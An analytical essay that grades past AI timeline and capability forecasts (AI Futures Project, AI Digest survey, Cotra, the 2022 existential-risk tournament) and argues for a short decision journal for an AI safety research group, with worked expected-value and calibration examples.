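AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the authors' past medians, much like a page from a decision journal. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The last row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reports that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

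| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025, after they found mistakes in their model and some progress disappointed them. They moved them to earlier dates in 2026, after AI systems became much better at coding. If urgency had made them ignore evidence, they probably would not have moved to later dates in 2025. But Kokotajlo's median shifted by about two and a half years in nine months, so any single version of the forecast is a rough estimate. Over a longer period, their largest revisions were all towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median was around 2050 in early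 2020, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

The next revision was the most dramatic. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can do all office work before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

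METR's estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues. They calculated from it that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. If the estimate is right, some of the people most alarmed about AI had been too confident that progress would be slower.

But it may be wrong. METR itself would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence in their report, so outsiders can't check it.

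The urgency Lifland and colleagues felt when writing their update could also have made them overconfident. They said they wanted to publish quickly because the topic was urgent, and that their modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as being "scared, sad, and angry", which a journal entry would record under the writer's state of mind. These feelings don't make the forecast wrong, and the group gave probabilities that a reviewer can score at the start of 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi argues that many people should have shortened their timelines months before METR's report, and that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

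Others think the scenario is still far ahead of reality. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. By late 2026 in the scenario, AI systems could complete coding tasks that would take a person several months. Naam estimates that on real work, AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

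Part of that gap comes from comparing different things. The scenario used METR's scale, which measures test tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer. Naam acknowledges that its writers expected a gap between such tests and real work, but estimates of its size differ widely. Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that the tasks AI systems can do at a 50% success rate inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than METR's tests suggested. Naam puts the gap at more than 30 times, although he uses an 80% success rate and a later date.

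The authors' forecasts since August 2026 will also be harder to grade because they are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. That condition is sensible for separating technology from politics, but Anthropic has already announced delays in how it uses new models. Unless the authors decide in advance how much slowing down would void a forecast, they could blame any miss on a slowdown.

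### The AI Digest survey

A single team's forecasts may reflect its own peculiarities, so it helps to look at a larger group. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, began asking people to forecast the state of AI a year later, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Half of the forecasters expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About 73% said they had some experience in AI, although most of those had worked in it for five years or less.

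| What they forecast | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
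| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good. Those for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and of the other three, one was too high and two were too low. The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the final score and the median after it was around 10% above, so the errors nearly cancelled out when the forecasts were combined.

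The forecasters badly underestimated revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the true figure, but it grew almost fivefold. People who worried about AI also expected the public to become worried much sooner than it did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for computer security, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts give a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three related questions are too few to tell much about the forecasters' accuracy. A fourth question, on persuasion, became void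 when OpenAI stopped rating it.

Some forecasters also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of these ranges did, close to perfect calibration. By comparison, 42% of the ranges that petroleum engineering students gave on general knowledge in the training experiment contained the answer. But on revenue, only 58% of the forecasters' ranges contained the outcome. Hundreds of people answering the same seven questions also provide much less evidence than hundreds of separate questions would.

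In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, while those who expected them later averaged 0.059. Higher is better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time, so people with longer timelines may have forecast slightly better, but the survey isn't good evidence of it. Nearly everyone expected such machines by 2040, so few were real sceptics, and the results are little guide to how people without any sense of urgency would have done.

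### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in the survey. She graded her own answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. She noticed that it was close to the companies' total revenue for 2025, and that she had misread the question, which asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve. She still counted the forecast as a bad miss, and worked out that she must have reached it by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate.

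Cotra then published forecasts for the end of 2026. As of early December, it's too soon to grade them, but the likely direction of some errors is already visible.

| Measure at the end of 2026 | Cotra's median | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task that AI can do half the time, as METR measures it | 24 hours | At least 16 hours, where METR's current tests stop being reliable |
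| Top score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities | 169 | 167 in September |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | Anthropic alone at a rate of about $67 billion in the third quarter |

AI systems have reached the limit of what METR can reliably measure. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours. Cotra had foreseen this problem and hoped that METR would have harder tasks in time. Without them, a reviewer may never learn how close her forecast of 24 hours was. Low scores could have shown that her forecast was too high, but no score can now show that it was too low. Anyone forecasting a benchmark result should decide beforehand how to grade the forecast if AI systems outgrow the benchmark.

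Cotra's index forecast looks close. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that a newer version of Astra matches Anthropic's best model on the index, but gives no figure. When Cotra wrote her forecast, the top score was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year, so extending the trend would have given about 169. If she turns out to be right, the trend will explain most of her accuracy.

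Her revenue forecast will probably be too low again. Zvi gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion in *AI #190*, or about $67 billion a year. OpenAI and xAI would then need only $43 billion between them to reach her median of about $110 billion, and OpenAI already had about $20 billion at the end of 2025. The total should still fall between her 20th percentile of $60 billion and her 80th percentile of $300 billion.

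Cotra also listed five things that AI probably wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026, and was about 80% sure of each. One was writing, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. She seems to have been wrong about this. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A strict judge might object that a person was involved, but the result would go far beyond what she thought unlikely. Since she expected to miss about one of the five, a single miss doesn't show that she was overconfident.

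She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. By her definition, that would mean the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. No company will try this, so a judge would have to rely on expert opinion. Even the AI Futures Project, after its latest revision, doesn't expect a comparable milestone until 2027.

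### The tournament of 2022 and a newer panel

These forecasters all take fast AI progress seriously, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also included many people who didn't. Its 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had settled by mid-2025.

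Both groups expected much less of AI than it achieved. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Their Brier scores for this event are similar, at 0.95 and 0.84, but their log scores are further apart, at 3.8 and 2.5.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
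|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters seem to have been too confident that AI progress would be slow, which is the opposite of the error that urgency would produce. But the four results are closer to one large surprise than to four, because all of them came from rapid improvement in the same kind of AI system. The forecasters also didn't underestimate technology in general, since they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did.

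Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat the "no change" baseline or the trend baseline. Many of the questions favoured these baselines because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, though "no change" would have missed the olympiad gold. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median showed no sign of beating the trend baseline.

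The correlations between accuracy on these early questions and people's estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that early accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust, but on this evidence a good record on questions about the next three years is no reason to prefer someone's view of human extinction. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

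The institute has since set up a panel called LEAP to survey experts about AI repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The panel counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Those dates can't be graded for decades, but the institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

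Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when these leaders predicted something within six months, people should have expected it in six to eighteen months. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code roughly fits this rule.

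Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he chose which forecasts to compare and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he found that his own forecasts had been too slow. Across the graded forecasts, people who feel urgency about AI have sometimes expected too much of it and sometimes too little, and the largest clear errors about AI capabilities came from people who expected less.

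### The forecasts missing from the record

People who publish grades of their own forecasts may not be typical forecasters. Someone who writes down probabilities and returns to them a year later is probably more careful than someone who says in conversation that everything will be over by 2028. The most overconfident claims may have been too vague to grade.

Even published grades can be hard to use. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), from an annual review of the industry, counts two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its ten forecasts from 2025. The success rate ranges from 20% if partial hits count as misses to 70% if they count as hits. Because the forecasts had no probabilities attached, readers can't tell whether either rate is better or worse than the writers expected.

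A larger gap is that nearly all these grades are for forecasts about AI capabilities or the wider world, such as revenue and public opinion. They don't show whether people who feel urgency can predict when they will finish their own work. In one small example, the AI Futures Project tentatively planned in April 2026 to update its timelines every quarter, but it published its second-quarter update in August because the team had been rushing to finish other publications. It had given no probability of being on time, so there is no forecast to score.

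There is even less evidence about impact forecasts. The closest evidence in the AI Digest survey comes from its questions about what companies would report. Many forecasters thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, because these might attract unwelcome scrutiny. This seems to be one reason they underestimated the result. They misjudged the companies as well as the technology, and the sprint group could easily misjudge a company when predicting that it will use the group's evaluations.

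Lifland recalls that he and his co-authors hoped *AI 2027* would reach a wide audience and make the risks feel more pressing, and he thinks it largely did. They published dozens of predictions about AI with the scenario, but their grading doesn't include a forecast of what the scenario itself would achieve.

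## What a journal can correct when time is short

Keeping a journal takes time, and the sprint group believes it has little. Whether a journal is worth that time depends partly on whether urgency makes people overconfident, and the experimental evidence for this is mixed.

### Deadlines and confidence

Psychologists usually study urgency by giving people too little time for a task. People tend to do worse under this pressure, but they often seem to know they are doing worse.

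*Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reports on 295 French students who tried to solve 18 visual puzzles and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers randomly assigned them ten minutes, twenty minutes or no time limit. Students with a limit got fewer puzzles right but were also less confident. The correlation between confidence and accuracy, a measure of discrimination, was about the same in all three groups (0.43 to 0.47).

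Students with no time limit took about twelve minutes on average, so a twenty-minute limit gave almost everyone enough time. Yet students with that limit finished in about ten minutes and did worse. Knowing about the deadline seems to have hurt their work. A research group with two years ahead of it could also rush when it doesn't need to.

Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012), in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, asked 97 nurses and student nurses to judge whether simulated patients were at risk of a medical crisis. A 20-second limit changed neither their accuracy nor their average confidence. Under the limit they were more confident about easy cases and less confident about hard ones, but the timed cases always came first, so practice may explain the difference. Experience affected average confidence more than the time limit did. The qualified nurses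 averaged 80% confidence and the students 73%, though both groups were right about 74% of the time.

In *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, Sidi, Morsanyi and Ackerman (2026) report the result closest to urgency-driven overconfidence. They asked some online volunteers to finish a study within 20 minutes and others within 30, but enforced neither limit. The 20-minute group solved 68% of the sudoku-style puzzles and the 30-minute group 74%, with no significant difference in confidence. However, that difference only just missed significance, and the deadline didn't predict overconfidence in a direct test. The researchers also ran the two conditions one after the other, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

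Other studies found lower confidence under pressure. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020), 109 clinicians and medical students answered medical questions with a search engine. When they felt very short of time, they were much less confident and got 41% right, compared with 65% when they felt they had plenty. But hard questions may have made them feel short of time. In *Need for cognition and external information search*, 90 people in the Netherlands also reported less confidence in their decisions under time pressure.

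Pressure may cause overconfidence less directly, by reducing the number of options people consider. In *What makes you so sure?*, Mayseless and Kruglanski found that people with a strong need for structure were more confident and thought of fewer alternative hypotheses. *The Need for Closure*, a research summary on a University of Maryland website, lists time pressure and fatigue among the conditions that may make people closed-minded. Stress may have a similar effect even without a deadline. In an experiment with 101 undergraduates, those under stress more often offered a solution before considering every alternative.

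The evidence from real strategic decisions is weaker. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, surveyed executives from 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or planned to. The study used four measures of how carefully the executives had handled information. Only one, the number of alternatives they considered, was related to stress, and the relationship was weak.

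None of these experiments tested the effect of believing that the world has two years left. They gave participants too few minutes to think, but an AI safety group can usually spare an afternoon. Urgency may plausibly make such groups overconfident, but nobody has shown that it does. A group can look for the effect in its own journal by comparing the forecasts it made when rushed or alarmed with its other forecasts. It will need many of them, because with 20 of each kind, even a gap of 20 percentage points in how often they came true could easily be chance.

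### What a journal can expose

The dated capability forecasts are the place to look for overconfidence about timelines. Forecasts of early indicators can be checked within months, although the main forecast may take years. In Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI, Greenblatt wanted early predictions that Anthropic expected to come true and he didn't, because these would help show who was right. The sprint group could look for similar disagreements among its own members. The most confident member gave full automation by the end of 2028 a 90% chance and the least confident gave it 35%, so the two could look for an event next spring on which they disagree just as much.

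Old entries can also reveal a deadline that keeps moving. Suppose someone gives full automation a 70% chance by the end of 2028, including 25% by the end of 2027. If 2027 passes without it and they learn nothing else, their forecast for 2028 should fall to 60% (0.45 ÷ 0.75). If they instead write "70% within two years" every January, comparing three entries will make the moving deadline obvious. Each revision might have a good reason, but someone relying on memory might not notice the pattern. A single outcome can't show whether the original 70% was reasonable.

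Overconfidence about the plan shows up sooner, when the first stage of the work comes due, or even earlier if the group looks up how late its past projects were. But a missed deadline doesn't prove that urgency was to blame, as GiveWell's experience shows. A group can also finish on time and produce something nobody needs, which would still count as a success when it scores its delivery forecasts.

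An outsider who reads the list of rejected options on the day of the decision can spot when a group is too sure that it has no alternative. The sprint group rejected a one-month pilot because it had "no time", but by its own forecast it probably had up to 27 months, and the pilot would have used less than 4% of them. The list leaves out options that nobody thought of, so the group could also ask the outsider to suggest one before it decides.

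### How much feedback a year provides

Suppose the group writes five forecasts at the end of each month, each due three months later. By the end of month 12, the forecasts from months 1 through 9 have come due, so 45 have settled and 15 are still open. If the group also makes two strategic forecasts at the start of each year, both due at the end of that year, it would need more than 22 years to settle 45 of them.

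If the group gave each of the 45 forecasts an 80% chance and only 27 came true, that would be strong evidence of overconfidence. If the forecasts were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time. The evidence would be weaker if the forecasts were about stages of the same project.

The two strategic forecasts can't provide much evidence whatever happens. If the group gave each an 80% chance and was right to do so, both would still fail about 4% of the time. If the group was overconfident, and events it rated at 80% happened only 60% of the time, both would fail just 16% of the time. Usually at least one would come true, and the group would see little reason to worry.

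Three months is also a long wait during a six-month sprint. The group would have only five results by the end of month 4, and 15 by the time the sprint was due to finish. With one-month forecasts, it would have five results by the end of month 2 and 25 by the time the sprint was due to finish. Shorter forecasts are usually about smaller things, but this group tends to misjudge whether a task will take two weeks or four.

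### When a better forecast changes the choice

A group can become better calibrated and still feel just as much urgency. Suppose the sprint is worth 10 points if AI research is fully automated early and 2 if it isn't, while the slow interpretability programme is worth 3 and 6 in the same two cases. If *p* is the chance of early automation, the expected value of the sprint is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*, and that of the programme is 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 3*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 4/11, so the sprint is better whenever *p* is above about 36%.

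If the group corrects its forecast from 80% to 50%, it should still choose the sprint, but if it corrects the forecast to 30%, it should keep the programme. Someone who corrects their forecast upward from 20% to 40% should switch to the sprint. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI might have needed an upward correction like this.

A third option can make a smaller correction matter. Suppose starting with a one-month pilot is worth 9 points if automation comes early, because the group would lose a little time, and 5 points if it doesn't, because the group could easily go back.

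| Chance of early automation | Sprint | Slow programme | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.4 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.2 |

Correcting the forecast from 80% to 50% now changes the best choice from the sprint to the pilot. In this example, the pilot is best for any forecast between about 14% and 75%. The group would gain more from considering the pilot than from improving its timeline forecast within that range.

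The group's delivery forecast can matter just as much. If the group realises that the evaluations will probably be late, it might lower the sprint's value under early automation from 10 points to 6. The sprint would then be better than the slow programme only if the probability of early automation were above 57%, so correcting the timeline forecast to 50% would reverse the choice. The group can calculate this threshold when it writes the entry, so that it knows which forecast errors would matter. It should also vary the points, since they are guesses too.

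### Grading a strategy in public

Anthropic (2026) grades part of its own safety strategy in public. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, mostly with target dates, and includes a dated log of which ones it has completed, delayed or dropped. Anthropic promises in its safety policy to "openly grade" its progress. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the goals are non-binding, and Anthropic introduced the Roadmap partly to compensate for other changes to the policy, including dropping a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objects that aspirational goals make sense only alongside firm commitments, and he sees none.

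The log does record real progress. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. It met the goal in October, almost three months early. Its automated system beat the best outside entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. Anthropic had described in advance how it would judge success, but it also judged the results itself.

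Some goals are harder to grade. In May, ten days before the deadline for the first phase of a security project, Anthropic moved the deadline to the end of September to free staff for other work. It later judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts. Scored as a delivery forecast, the original date would have been a miss, with the change of priorities recorded as the reason.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording of its goals and some statements of confidence, but these are in words, such as "highly confident" and "moderate confidence". Anthropic met two goals it was highly confident about and one, on getting around its safeguards, in which it had moderate confidence. In October it retired a fourth, about keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its published principles, after meeting parts of it. If "highly confident" means 90%, "moderate confidence"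 means 65%, and the fourth goal is also treated as a 65% forecast, the Brier score for the four is about 0.07 with the fourth counted as met and about 0.14 with it counted as missed. Anthropic gave neither the probabilities nor a yes-or-no grade, so nobody can say which score is right.

The retired goal also shows why it helps to state confidence in each part separately. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would make good use of interpretability when assessing its models, and highly confident in the rest of the assessment work. By October, all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence, but the company had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended.

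Goals also serve a different purpose from forecasts. Anthropic hopes that public goals will push its departments to work together, so it might reasonably choose a date it has only a 60% chance of meeting. But readers can't learn about its calibration unless it also publishes the 60%. Some goals are almost certain to be met, such as the goal of publishing, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to publish one. A useful forecast would give the chance that it publishes the proposal.

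Without numbers, it's also hard to tell when a company has changed its mind. In March 2025, Anthropic expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. In the Roadmap, it says it is "plausible" that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The second statement sounds less confident, but it describes a different event, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic's view has changed.

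### Objections to keeping a journal

If AI research is fully automated in 2028, a lesson that arrives in 2029 may be useless. This objection is largely right for forecasts about timelines. Even the AI Futures Project, which tracks several indicators closely, guessed in early 2026 that at the end of the year it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether AI's rapid rise to superintelligence would begin in 2027. But the group keeping the journal can learn about its deadlines within weeks, and about its neglected options on the first day. Later lessons are most valuable if AI progress is slower than the group expects, because it will then have many more decisions to make.

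Writing also takes time away from the work. If all ten members spend two hours on the full entry, and one person spends an hour a month on forecasts for six months, the total is 26 hours. The sprint itself takes about 10,400 hours if everyone works 40 hours a week. So the journal saves more time than it takes if it spares one person a week of wasted work. Writing predictions carelessly can waste more time than it saves. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was encouraging staff in 2016 to make predictions without putting much effort into making sure they could be measured later. Staff later found some of their predictions too vague to grade.

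Some people dislike putting a number on a guess because "70%" sounds like a measurement. Rounding to the nearest ten points makes the number look less exact and adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. The group should also report the range of its members' estimates. Replacing the numbers with words would hide their disagreement without improving anyone's guess. People outside the group are more likely to mistake the guess for a measurement, because a funder or journalist may repeat the 70% and leave out the range.

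A frank entry could embarrass the group if it leaked, and a funder might lose interest in a project after reading that its own staff gave it a 30% chance of success. Anthropic publishes a redacted Roadmap, mainly to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, and shares the full version with all full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. A small group could similarly publish its predictions and keep its doubts private. Outsiders would know less, but that is better than having everyone soften their doubts in case a stranger reads them.

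The research on accountability suggests that publishing a forecast may also make people defend it. But the AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines within months of publishing *AI 2027*. Its reputation depends partly on its willingness to revise forecasts, so other organisations may find this harder. Greenblatt thinks that if Anthropic's forecast fails, its supporters should admit this and change their views. This is easier if the forecast came with a probability and a review date, because then everyone expects a revision.

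### A ten-minute version

When there isn't time for a full entry, one person can write a short one. The example uses the invented sprint and the 36% threshold from the comparison with the slow programme.

| Minutes | What to write | What the sprint group might have written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The date, the decision and who set the deadline | 5 October 2026. All ten of us build evaluations until 5 April 2027. We set the deadline ourselves. |
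| 2 | The best rejected option and its cost | A one-month pilot with three people. It would use one of the 27 months we think we have. |
| 2 | The forecast that matters most, and when it would change the choice | Full automation by the end of 2028: 70%. Below 36% we would keep the old programme. |
| 2 | The chance of finishing on time, based on past projects | 25%. Our last two projects took twice as long as planned. |
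| 2 | The strongest reason against | Only two of us have built an evaluation before. |
| 1 | The review date and the reviewer | 15 January 2027. The operations manager. |

Ten minutes would have been enough to notice the two main weaknesses in the group's plan, the unrealistic deadline and the neglected pilot. The short version leaves out most of the group's beliefs and the spread of its estimates. For a major decision, the group can add these later in the week, with a new date, as long as no results have arrived. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a short entry improves decisions.

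Even a short journal can become a ritual. Signs of this are that every forecast is 70%, every reason against is "it may take longer than we think", and people write the entry after they have announced the decision. People may also keep postponing reviews, or a condition for reversing course may be met without anyone mentioning it, as happened during the sprint. If nobody can name a decision that the journal changed in the past year, the group should drop the fields that reviewers never use, or stop keeping the journal for a while.

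Anthropic similarly stopped routinely checking samples of its training data for conflicts with Claude's published principles, after a check found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching. It later checked another sample and again found nothing new. A group whose forecasts have matched the results for a year could stop making them every month and write ten new ones after six months. But a review that never finds a problem may just be weak. To test this, the group can give an outsider the journal entry for an old decision that it knows it reasoned badly about, and see whether they spot the mistake.
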